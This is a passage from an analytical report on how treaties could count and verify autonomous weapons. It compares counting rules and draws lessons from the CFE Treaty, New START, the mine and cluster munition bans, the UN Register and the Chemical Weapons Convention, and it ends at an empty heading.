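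The hardest conflict to resolve concerns South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun. Sources disagree about both whether it could fire without an operator's approval and where it served. SIPRI states that it was never deployed in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there. Yet in the same passage SIPRI cites an article from the American military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". Researchers who cannot establish from public sources whether the gun stood inside the zone are unlikely to establish which mode it was in.

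### One arsenal, three totals

Suppose a state holds 40 automatic ship guns, 200 radar-hunting munitions and 50,000 remotely operated drones, 5,000 of which carry terminal guidance software. Even if everyone agrees on these numbers, the total number of autonomous weapons can vary widely depending on the counting rule.

Counting only dedicated systems, which are built to find and attack targets without an operator, gives a total of 240. Adding drones with software that can complete an attack raises the total to 5,240, and adding every drone that could take the software raises it to 50,240. Under a cap of 1,000, the state could add 760 weapons by the first count, but would have about five times the limit by the second and fifty times by the third. A list of models, like SIPRI's, would have three or four entries for the whole arsenal, and a list of countries would have one.

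The rules also react differently when the arsenal changes. Each row of the table below starts from the original arsenal and makes one change.

| Change | Dedicated systems | Installed software | Capacity to take software |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 5,240 | 50,240 |
| The state installs the software on 20,000 more drones | 240 | 25,240 | 50,240 |
| It buys 200 more radar-hunting munitions | 440 | 5,440 | 50,440 |
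| It loses 10,000 drones in battle, 1,000 of them with the software | 240 | 4,240 | 40,240 |

The first rule is the easiest to check, because the guns and munitions are distinct objects that a factory has to build, but it misses the software. This is acceptable if the software only steers a drone to a vehicle that the pilot has marked, since the American directive and the Geneva text both leave such drones out of the autonomous category. But if the software can also search for vehicles by itself, the gap is serious, because those 5,000 drones would then belong in the total under both definitions. Someone who knows only that the drones carry "AI guidance" cannot tell which kind of software they have.

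The second rule comes closest to what worries governments, but it is the hardest to check because the total can rise by 20,000 overnight and fall back before an inspection.

Software updates do not change the total under the third rule, because loading the software changes nothing that it counts. Its weakness is that drones make up almost all of the total, while the 240 weapons built to choose their own targets make up less than half of one per cent. Doubling the stock of radar-hunting munitions would alarm any neighbour that relies on air-defence radars, but it would raise the total by only 0.4 per cent. A 2 per cent error in the drone count would be 1,000 drones, four times the number of guns and munitions together. A treaty that used this rule would need separate limits for drones and for dedicated systems, so that changes in one could not hide changes in the other.

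A state at war would struggle to keep any drone total current. If it started with 50,000 drones and lost 1,000 a day, it would use up that stock in 50 days, and a yearly count would be out of date for most of the year.

### What public sources can support

Public sources usually show that a model exists, who makes it and, often, who has bought it. Companies advertise their products, the press reports exports, and videos show wreckage. Scharre and Horowitz, for example, named Turkey, South Korea, India and China as buyers of the Harpy. Public sources reveal much less about what the software does and how many weapons a state holds, and a limit on autonomous weapons would depend on both.

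Manufacturers have a reason to overstate what their weapons can do. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most military systems with reported autonomous navigation merely follow a series of coordinates that a person has entered. A count of such systems based on brochures would therefore have been much higher than one based on how they worked. Outsiders also cannot test some claims. Kongsberg makes a Norwegian anti-ship missile that picks out ships by comparing them with stored images, and it puts the probability of the missile attacking a civilian ship by mistake close to zero. Boulanin and Verbruggen could only report this as the company's statement.

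A manufacturer can also have a reason to play down autonomy. DODAAM, a South Korean company, designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to detect, warn and shoot people without an operator. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the order to fire. According to DODAAM, all its users have chosen this mode. That may well be true, but the company benefits if the public believes it, and the gun still has the fully autonomous mode.

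Secrecy has the opposite effect from advertising and lowers the totals. The criteria by which missile defences and protection systems rank their targets are usually classified, and SIPRI found too little information on the American LRASM anti-ship missile to describe how it selects targets. Whole programmes may be missing for the same reason. SIPRI and Roff both worked from SIPRI's ranking of the hundred largest arms companies, which omits China because there was too little data on Chinese sales. SIPRI added China anyway, and Roff marked it with an asterisk. An inventory based on public sources therefore tends to make open countries look better armed with autonomous weapons than secretive ones, a bias that a government negotiating with a secretive rival will not accept.

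Operating modes cause a separate problem, because a weapon's specification does not show how its owner uses it. Azerbaijan's forces used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 and hit six Armenian military targets, including a bus full of volunteers. SIPRI rightly lists the Harop as able to attack alone, but an operator was reportedly in the loop, so these attacks would not count as autonomous. If a database listed the Harop as both "autonomous" and "used in combat", readers could wrongly conclude that they were.

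Researchers can reduce some of these errors by asking for three independent sources, provided that the three do not all repeat the same press release. SIPRI's reliability grades also help, because readers can see which information rests on weak evidence. SIPRI also usefully reports the 31 systems it was unsure about separately from the 49 known to attack on their own. Some mistakes still get through. The CNAS appendix dates the introduction of the Patriot to 2002, although American forces had fired it in the 1991 Gulf War, so the entry probably mixes up two versions. Since an upgrade can change what a weapon does on its own, an inventory needs to record the version as well as the name.

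Researchers who code the weapons also have to interpret vague terms. Roff complained that the American definition leaves "select" unclear, and asked whether it meant "detect". Two careful researchers with the same brochure could therefore disagree about whether a radar selects targets.

### Treaty baseline or watch list

None of these inventories could serve as a treaty baseline, the agreed number of weapons that each party holds when a limit begins. Scharre and Horowitz counted countries, Roff and SIPRI counted models, and none of them recorded how many of each weapon a state owns. SIPRI's dataset also omits guided munitions, some of which would fall under the Geneva text, and its information dates from April 2017, when the use of machine learning to recognise targets was still experimental.

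Better research would not fully solve this, because even a close estimate by outsiders is a risky baseline. Suppose a treaty freezes every party at its estimated level, and researchers credit a state with 400 radar-hunting munitions when it has 200. The state may then legally build 200 more. If they had estimated 100, the state would have been in violation on the first day and would probably have refused to sign. Only the owner knows the true figure, so the owner has to declare it and others have to be able to check it.

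The inventories are more useful as public watch lists. A diplomat who wants to know whether a proposed wording covers the Brimstone or the Harop can go through the SIPRI report model by model, and Boulanin and Verbruggen recommended this kind of case study to the Geneva group. A list can also expose a false declaration. If a state declared that it had no weapons able to choose their own targets, but a trade magazine had photographed its Harpies, other parties could ask about them. A weapon's absence from such a list would not prove that a state lacks it.

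Watch lists are less reliable for measuring growth, since a total can rise just because researchers work longer. Roff's dataset has 284 systems in Conn's account and 256 "to date" in the project's slides, but the difference is not evidence of 28 new weapons. To show a real trend, a group would have to apply the same rule to the same countries every year and record models that entered service separately from older ones it had just discovered.

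Governments could examine the 49 models in SIPRI's smaller total one at a time and state whether a limit should apply to each. A current list would be longer, especially for drones, and governments would disagree about some entries. But a disagreement about a named missile with known characteristics is easier to settle than one about the meaning of "select". Once governments had decided, each owner would know which stocks it has to count.

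## How conventional arms treaties define and count weapons

The most thorough system for checking what states declare about their conventional weapons was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed in Paris in November 1990. It limited battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, so that neither alliance could mass its forces for a surprise attack. Officers from rival armies would have to agree on what they saw at each other's bases, so the negotiators needed definitions that both sides could apply without trusting each other.

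### Measuring a tank

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (UK Foreign Office, 1993) defined a battle tank as a self-propelled armoured vehicle with heavy firepower, high cross-country mobility and strong protection that does not mainly carry troops. Inspectors could argue about each of those qualities, so the negotiators added figures. A tracked armoured fighting vehicle counted as a battle tank if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn through a full circle. New wheeled vehicles that met the other criteria also counted, so a state could not escape the limit by replacing tracks with wheels. Because inspectors could have disagreed about the weight of the same vehicle, the treaty also defined unladen weight, which excluded fuel, ammunition, crew, tools and removable reactive armour.

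| Category | Test |
|---|---|
| Battle tank | At least 16.5 tonnes, with a gun of at least 75 mm |
| Heavy armament combat vehicle | At least 6 tonnes, with a gun of at least 75 mm, and neither a tank nor a troop carrier |
| Armoured infantry fighting vehicle | Carries an infantry squad and has a cannon of at least 20 mm |
| Armoured personnel carrier | Carries an infantry squad and, as a rule, has a weapon of less than 20 mm |
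| Artillery | Calibre of at least 100 mm |
| Combat aircraft | Armed and equipped to engage targets, with no numerical threshold |
| Attack helicopter | Equipped for guided weapons and with an integrated system for aiming them, with no numerical threshold |

This method suited ground vehicles because the gun and armour that make a tank dangerous also make it heavy and easy to recognise, and an owner needs a workshop to change them. Aircraft were harder to define because no weight or wingspan separates a fighter from a training jet, so the negotiators relied on what the aircraft could do. The definition of an attack helicopter depends on its aiming system, and is the closest the treaty comes to the functional definitions that states now use for autonomous weapons.

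The definitions in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe are outdated. Those for aircraft and helicopters do not mention a pilot, so read literally, they make a quadcopter that drops grenades a "combat helicopter". They also make a quadcopter that fires guided munitions with its own aiming system an "attack helicopter", and the treaty limited each alliance to 2,000 of those.

Physical thresholds could work for weapons whose autonomy is visible in their hardware. A treaty could describe the Phalanx as a ship's gun with its own search and tracking radars, and the Harpy as an expendable aircraft with a warhead and a seeker for radar signals. Thresholds would not work for small strike drones, because their versions may differ only in software.

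### Lists, photographs and look-alikes

Inspectors rarely had to weigh equipment, because a protocol to the treaty listed every existing type by name, such as the American M-1 and the Soviet T-72. All models and versions of a listed tank counted as tanks. Each state supplied photographs of its listed types from the side, front and top, with a gauge to show scale. A state that brought a new type into service had to send the others its technical data and photographs. The parties then had 60 days to start updating the list, and could do so without amending the treaty.

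A list of this kind would avoid several problems with definitions of autonomy. If governments listed the Phalanx and "all models and versions" of it, the gun would count whether it was in manual or automatic mode, and nobody would have to decide what "select" means each time an inspector saw one.

But the list depended on visible differences, so states did not have to photograph versions that looked much the same from outside. This was harmless for tanks but would be a serious gap for drones. Updates also required consensus, so a state could keep its own new weapon off the list by objecting. Makers of small drones change their products far more often than tank factories did, so a list that took months to update would always be out of date.

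Some vehicles looked like troop carriers but did other work, such as serving as command posts. The treaty called these "look-alikes" and left them outside the ceilings if they had no gun of 20 millimetres or more and could not carry an infantry squad. Owners had to photograph the interior, and inspectors could have the doors and hatches opened. The Soviet MT-LB, a light armoured carrier, counted as a look-alike only after its owner had removed the seats along the left side and welded ammunition racks in their place at six or more points.

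Combat-capable training jets needed a more thorough conversion. A state could exclude up to 550 jets of seven listed Soviet models from its total by removing the weapon mountings, firing controls and aiming equipment and removing or cutting the wiring. Beforehand, it gave the other parties a diagram of the weapon systems and photographs of each component's position before and after removal.

The principle behind these rules is that an owner must physically remove a capability to earn an exemption, and a promise not to use it is not enough. That would be a good principle for autonomous weapons, but it is hard to apply to a strike drone. The pilot needs the drone's camera, and the drone needs its computer to stay in the air, so removing either would ground it. An owner could install a less capable computer, but swapping the old one back in takes minutes, whereas refitting hundreds of aircraft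 with weapon mountings and wiring would take workshops months.

### Declarations, ceilings and inspections

Each alliance could have at most 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters in the treaty area. A single state could have at most about a third of the two alliances' combined total, or 13,300 tanks. Everything in the area that met a definition counted, including tanks stored without a crew or fuel. There were narrow exceptions, such as items still in the factory, museum pieces and equipment crossing the area within seven days.

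States declared what they held and where, and updated the figures every year. Governments could publish these figures as official statistics. For example, the UK government's *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2017) lists the country's tanks, artillery and other treaty equipment on 1 January of each year.

Under the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, each state had to open a share of its declared units and storage sites to foreign inspectors so that other states could check its declarations. The share was 20 per cent in the first 120 days, 10 per cent a year while states destroyed their surplus, 20 per cent in another 120-day period after that, and 15 per cent a year from then on. Teams of up to nine people could bring binoculars, cameras, tape measures and laptops, and could spend up to 48 hours at a site.

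Sampling can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose a state has 200 declared units, which allows inspectors to visit 30 a year. If it hides surplus tanks at ten units and inspectors choose at random, they have about an 80 percent chance of visiting at least one of the ten. If it cheats at only one unit, it has an 85 percent chance of escaping notice, but the breach is also much smaller. This is close to Nitze's standard, which tolerates violations too small to matter in a war.

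Inspectors could also ask to search undeclared places, in areas of up to 65 square kilometres. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, an American commentary, the host could refuse these "challenge" inspections but not a visit to a declared site within the quota. The commentary also notes that tanks belonging to naval infantry counted towards the ceilings, but inspectors could visit the units holding them only through a challenge inspection.

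Inspectors had only the access they needed to confirm the number and type of equipment by eye. Hosts could cover sensitive items with a shroud. They could also refuse entry to rooms whose only entrances were personnel doors no more than two metres wide, and refuse to open containers with a dimension of less than two metres, though they had to declare whether any treaty-limited equipment was inside. These limits protected secrets without weakening verification much, because a tank cannot fit through a two-metre door.

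These access rules would defeat the purpose of inspections for drones. A room behind an ordinary door can hold hundreds of strike drones, and a container long enough for a Harpy can be less than two metres high. Even an inspector who found a drone would have no right to examine more than its outward type. Quotas, declared sites and random selection would work well for autonomous weapons, but the access rules would have to allow much closer examination.

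### How the treaty ended

The treaty worked for many years. NATO credits it with the reduction or destruction of about 60,000 pieces of equipment since 1992, while the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* counts more than 52,000 through 2008, along with some 6,000 inspections. States also went well below the ceilings, with fewer than 25,000 tanks remaining in the area at the time of NATO's count, against a limit of 40,000.

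Political changes undermined the treaty after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. In 1999 the parties agreed on an adapted version with national limits, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia had withdrawn forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia also objected to the special limits on its forces in its border regions, and to the lack of any limits on four new NATO members. It suspended its participation in December 2007, and in 2011 the United States stopped sharing data with Russia and admitting Russian inspectors. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023. The same day, Sullivan (2023), the American national security adviser, announced in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* that the United States would suspend its obligations from 7 December, citing the withdrawal and the war in Ukraine. NATO said it would be unsustainable for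 its members to keep to the treaty while Russia did not.

The disputes were about where forces stood and who had agreed to their presence, not about definitions. The data exchanges had already revealed breaches. Other governments knew, for instance, that Russia had exceeded its limits in the border regions while staying within its overall totals, but this did not make Russia comply. A sound definition of autonomous weapons would likewise help states detect violations, but it would not make a state keep a treaty it no longer considered worthwhile.

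### Counting a bomber as one warhead

Arms control negotiators have sometimes agreed on a count they knew to be wrong. The clearest case is New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that entered into force in 2011 and expired in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, it limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and to 1,550 deployed warheads. For missiles, the treaty counted the warheads on board. But under Article III of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, "one nuclear warhead shall be counted for each deployed heavy bomber", however many it carried.

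The rule counts each bomber as one warhead, but a bomber can carry many more. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) put the capacity of American and Russian bombers at between six and 20 weapons each. A side with 60 bombers able to carry 16 weapons apiece would have declared 60 warheads, although it could have loaded 960. The federation criticised the rule because an earlier treaty had attributed realistic numbers to bombers, and because each side could use the room this left under the warhead limit to put more warheads on its missiles, which reach their targets much faster.

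American officials justified the rule by noting that neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on board its bombers, so a count of loaded weapons would have given zero for every aircraft, even though the weapons were in storage nearby. Counting one per bomber was a compromise between zero and a full load. The rule probably also appealed to both sides because counting the real weapons would have meant letting inspectors into the bunkers that held them. Another likely reason is that bombers are poorly suited to a surprise attack, since they take hours to arrive and their crews can turn back, and the separate limit of 700 already kept their number down. Both governments could accept an inaccurate figure because they understood the error and it applied to both of them.

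The main attraction of this kind of counting rule for autonomous weapons is that it assigns an object a fixed number whatever its current state. A SPICE-250 bomb, whose classification can change with a user setting, would always count as one. Such a rule could also keep large drone fleets from obscuring changes in the number of dedicated systems. The state in the earlier example held 240 dedicated systems and 50,000 drones. If every hundred drones counted as one, its total would be 740, and buying 200 more radar-hunting munitions would raise that total by 27 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent.

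The weakness is that the count would stay at 740 even if the state installed target-finding software on every drone it owned. For bombers, the gap between the declared and real numbers was limited, because each aircraft could carry only so many weapons and satellites could watch the bombers' few bases. A drone's potential changes whenever someone writes better software, so states would have to renegotiate the ratio regularly.

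### Mines and the person who sets them off

Treaties with humanitarian aims usually ban a weapon outright, so they need a definition but no numerical limit. The 1997 Ottawa Convention, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, covers mines whose design lets a person set them off by "presence, proximity or contact", with an explosion that wounds, disables or kills. A mine's weight, calibre and sophistication are irrelevant. A 1996 protocol had applied only to mines "primarily designed" to explode in this way. The Ottawa Convention dropped the word "primarily", which had let states argue that a mine had some other main purpose.

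The mine ban's definition depends on who or what triggers the explosion. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) treats this as a precedent for autonomous weapons, because the ban does not cover mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. One government told researchers that a soldier with such a mine "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision". On this reading, drafters in the 1990s had already used a single sentence to separate weapons under human control from weapons without it.

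The precedent is strongest for simple triggers such as a pressure fuze. Even among mines, though, an accessory can change a weapon's legal status. The treaty allows a soldier to fire the American Claymore, a mine that throws steel balls in one direction, with a hand-held switch, but forbids fitting it with a tripwire. An inspector who finds a crate of Claymores cannot tell which method their owner intends to use, just as an inspector of strike drones cannot tell which software their owner will load. Unlike software, tripwires are physical objects that a state can destroy and others can look for.

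### The cluster munitions exemption

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Some submunitions that fail to explode injure people years later. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans weapons that release explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each, but exempts a munition that meets five conditions at once. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* explains that a weapon meeting only four of them is still a cluster munition and is banned.

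The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban, and one of the conditions is that each submunition must detect and engage a single target by itself. States agreed on this legal test for weapons that use sensors to find their targets, years before the Geneva talks on autonomy began. The convention does not provide for inspectors, so each government applies the test to its own stocks. Foreign experts could verify compliance with most of the test if they had access.

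| Condition | How an inspector could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Open or X-ray a sample and count | Whether the sample matches the rest of the stock |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Weigh them | The same |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Examine the sensor and warhead, then fire over a range with several vehicles and decoys | How the software behaves in places unlike the range |
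| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Fire over empty ground and see whether every submunition explodes | How often it fails in mud or after years in storage |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Find the battery or other part that must run out, and measure how long it lasts | The condition of older stock |

Two weapons show how the test works. The BONUS, a Swedish-French artillery shell, is generally considered exempt. It releases two submunitions of about 6.5 kilograms each, which scan the ground as they fall and fire at a vehicle. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon also uses sensors to find vehicles, but it releases ten canisters with four small warheads in each. It fails the first condition whether one counts the canisters or the warheads, and each warhead weighs less than 4 kilograms. An inspector could establish this by opening the weapon, counting its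 parts and weighing the warheads.

Live tests take more effort. If inspectors fired 30 submunitions over empty ground and all 30 destroyed themselves, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 10 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it was below 1 per cent, they would need to fire about 300 without a failure. The convention avoids this problem by requiring the mechanism to be present and setting no maximum failure rate. This makes the rule easier to check but weaker, because an unreliable mechanism also satisfies it.

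Treaty drafters could copy the structure of the exemption. A weapon must have every feature on a list, most of them physical, to qualify, so each added feature makes the ban harder to evade. China instead required a weapon to have all five of its listed characteristics before it would be banned, which gives an owner a way to avoid the ban for each characteristic on the list. A treaty on autonomy could cover every weapon that can select a target and exempt only those that, for example, have a fixed mounting, fire only at objects above a certain speed and switch off after a set time.

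The exemption's purpose does not carry over to autonomous weapons, because the drafters wanted fewer unexploded remnants and treated the ability to find a target as an advantage. A BONUS shell fired into an area where tanks might be would probably count as autonomous under the Geneva text, since the submunition chooses which vehicle to attack. The ability to find a target, which helps exempt the shell from the cluster munitions ban, could therefore bring it under a ban on autonomous weapons.

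### Checking compliance without inspectors

By 30 April each year, parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions report their stocks, the munitions they have destroyed and the technical details of each type, including photographs. They have eight years to destroy their stocks, with extensions possible. A party that doubts another's compliance can request clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other has 28 days to answer. The matter can then go to a meeting of all the parties, which can suggest ways to resolve it but cannot order an inspection. The Ottawa Convention requires similar reports. Its parties can also vote to send a fact-finding mission, but they sent none in the treaty's first 25 years.

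Much of the scrutiny comes from nongovernmental groups. In the late 1990s, campaigners against mines set up the Landmine Monitor, a network of researchers who publish yearly reports on each country. They compare official declarations with press reports, evidence from mine clearers and their own correspondence with governments, and publish the discrepancies. The project later expanded to cluster munitions, with reports such as the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, which covers government policy and practice.

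This works for mines because they stay in the ground. Deminers can dig one up and identify the model, and hospitals record mine injuries. A monitor could also establish that someone had used a Harpy by identifying its parts after it was destroyed. But investigators could seldom tell from the wreckage of a small strike drone whether a pilot or a program had picked the target. An organisation like the Monitor could therefore document the spread of models, but documenting forbidden use would be much harder.

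Outside scrutiny has not stopped governments from leaving treaties, either. In the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Siem Reap-Angkor Action Plan 2025–2029* (2025), the parties acknowledge growing use of improvised mines and a rising number of victims, and aim to strengthen compliance. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the convention because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. They left openly, after giving notice, so better inspections would not have stopped them.

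The UN Register of Conventional Arms requires even less of states. Since 1992, governments have been able to report voluntarily each year how many major weapons they exported and imported in seven categories, and to add their holdings and purchases from domestic producers. The register defines a tank by the same thresholds as the European treaty, a weight of 16.5 tonnes and a gun calibre of 75 millimetres. Since a 2016 review, it has listed armed uncrewed aircraft as a separate group within combat aircraft. Its most useful feature is that the exporter and the importer can both report the same sale. If an exporter reports sending 100 loitering munitions and the buyer reports receiving 80, others can ask about the difference.

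A voluntary column for autonomous weapons would be easy to add and would give some information about exports of weapons like the Harpy. It would miss software, which crosses borders without a shipment, and weapons that a state builds for itself, unless that state chose to declare them. Reporting is uneven, and far fewer states take part than in the early 2000s.

### Whether a limit needs inspection at all

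Researchers disagree about how much verification matters. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that enforceable agreements on AI seem to need good verification, because states that cannot detect cheating quickly will be tempted to cheat first. Baker's evidence comes from nuclear treaties, where the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures, while a weaker system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, including in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb. Baker also argues that preparation could make verification manageable, but this applies less well to weapons, because the paper is about training large AI models on specialised chips, and a drone's software needs far less equipment.

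Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, accept that states need to know what others are doing but do not think this always takes a formal system. Intelligence agencies can provide enough transparency for some weapons, and mutual restraint has sometimes held without a written agreement. They put more weight on clear and simple rules, such as "no gas", and on whether armies can follow them in practice. Early limits on submarine warfare collapsed because crews could not comply without endangering themselves. They think armies show restraint in wartime because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind.

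The ban on blinding laser weapons supports their position. States adopted it in 1995 under the same convention that hosts the Geneva talks, before anyone had used the weapons in war, and Scharre and Lamberth judge that it has worked remarkably well without inspectors. But they consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit, and blinding lasers offered little that armies could not achieve in other ways. Drones that find their own targets when jamming cuts the pilot's link are far more useful. The Biological Weapons Convention is a counterexample, since it also lacks inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

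*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uppsala University, sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the strength of their oversight. In the strongest category, an independent body can check what states report. In the second, states report on themselves, and in the third, parties can only raise concerns. The fourth and largest category, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, has no oversight. (The article's heading applies this figure to weapons, but the data concern agreements.) States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

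Wan and colleagues show how many agreements lack oversight, but not how often states broke them. Their figures therefore do not establish their conclusion that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse. The European treaty had some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed and still collapsed, while the laser ban has lasted without any inspections. States may also write weak oversight into agreements that they expect to be easy to keep, in which case a simple comparison of success rates would make oversight look less useful than it is.

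Specifying the type of limit narrows the disagreement. A ban on weapons that target people could rely partly on stigma, published evidence and a simple rule, as the mine ban does, because its supporters benefit even if some states do not join. A numerical cap between military rivals could not rely on these measures, because a state that secretly exceeded the cap would gain an advantage. Without checks, each side would have to assume that the other was doing so.

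Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states copy the process that led to the cluster munitions treaty, in which states left the consensus forum, set a deadline, allowed votes and worked with campaigners. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since. Starting without such states may be acceptable for a humanitarian ban, but a cap on numbers would cover very few weapons if the states that own most of them stayed out.

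## How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines and inspects dual-use items

A farmer could also use the camera and computer on a strike drone, so a treaty that limits them must distinguish the two uses. Chemical arms control has dealt with this problem since the 1990s. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a liquid used to make sulfur mustard (mustard gas). According to Haz-Map, a database of hazardous chemicals, textile printers also use it to dissolve dyes, and manufacturers put it in ballpoint ink. Banning thiodiglycol would have shut down ordinary factories, but leaving it out of the treaty would have let any state stockpile the main ingredient of a chemical weapon.

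The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a ban that can apply to any toxic chemical, depending on its purpose. Routine inspections are instead based on lists of chemicals and on tonnages, and are carried out by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Article II of the Convention counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (ingredients) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

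The condition about types and quantities stops a state from escaping the ban by declaring a harmless purpose. A defence laboratory that tests gas masks can justify holding a few grams of sarin, a nerve agent, but not ten tonnes. Inspectors can therefore judge intent largely from the types and amounts of chemicals they find.

The criterion also covers chemicals that no list mentions. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog and absent from the treaty's lists. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people falls under Article II, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Whether a substance is lawful can also depend on where and how it is used. Police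 may use the tear gas CS against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. OPCW teams have confirmed CS in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine.

The treaty uses a different test for munitions, which count as chemical weapons if they were "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. The chemical, the munition and the equipment for using it count as weapons "together or separately", so an empty shell built for sarin is a chemical weapon even if the sarin is in another country.

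### Three schedules and their thresholds

The OPCW cannot monitor every chemical, so an annex to the treaty sorts the ones that most need attention into three schedules. The schedules determine who has to report and admit inspectors, but holding an unlisted chemical as a weapon is still illegal. According to UK government guidance for companies, the schedules roughly reflect commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains weapons with little or no civilian use, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk.

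The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) illustrates the system with sulfur mustard, which is in Schedule 1. Two of its ingredients, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, are in Schedules 2 and 3 respectively. The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because a company could convert their equipment to make weapons.

| Category | Example | A site must declare its work above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) |
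|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sulfur mustard | 100 grams, or any amount if made for protective work | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A | Amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Thionyl chloride | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

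The inspection threshold is generally ten times the declaration threshold, according to *Thresholds*, a page from NACWC, the Indian authority that implements the treaty. This two-step system gives the OPCW a broad picture of the industry without sending inspectors to every small user.

### One chemical through the system

Suppose a country has three companies that handle thiodiglycol. A chemical plant makes 40 tonnes a year, a textile printer uses 6 tonnes, and a workshop buys 800 kilograms.

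The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out how the chemical plant must declare its work and how it is inspected. Within 90 days of the end of each year, the government reports how much the plant produced, used and sold, and for what purposes. It also forecasts the coming year's activity. Inspectors choose dates the plant cannot predict and give at least 48 hours' notice. They can come at most twice a year and stay for up to 96 hours, unless both sides agree to a longer stay. They check records, look at storage tanks, pipes and waste, and take samples to see whether the plant has made anything undeclared.

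Inspectors can use the records to calculate whether any thiodiglycol is missing. If the plant started the year with 3 tonnes and made 40, it had 43 tonnes to account for. If it shipped 38 tonnes and has 4 left, one tonne is unexplained. That tonne could produce at most about 1.3 tonnes of mustard. The plant might explain the gap with a record of a spill or a spoiled batch. Governments also report imports and exports of the chemical for each trading partner, so a false sales figure may not match the figure from the buyer's country.

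The textile printer has to declare its 6 tonnes but does not receive routine inspections. The workshop is exempt from both requirements. But if its owner intends to make mustard, those 800 kilograms are already a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, and the police would be responsible for finding them. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, explains that parties must make the treaty's prohibitions part of their criminal law, which binds individuals, and describes this as a division of labour between national agencies and the international body.

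The thresholds allow such gaps by design. Russia declared a stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. A tonne of mustard agent could kill many people in a terrorist attack, but Nitze's standard for verification concerns the military balance between large states, which a tonne would not change.

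### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only sites that states have declared. Article IX also lets any party demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The host can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment and logging off computers.

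No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A state that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a counter-accusation. States have used milder procedures instead. Ukraine, for example, has asked the OPCW for technical help in examining suspected attacks on its own territory, a request that does not require Russia's consent.

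The OPCW cannot request a challenge inspection itself. In March 2026 Arias called allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war a serious concern, but told the Executive Council that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative". The procedure may still deter some cheating, since a state cannot be sure that nobody will request an inspection, but we cannot measure this effect from the record.

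### What the OPCW has achieved

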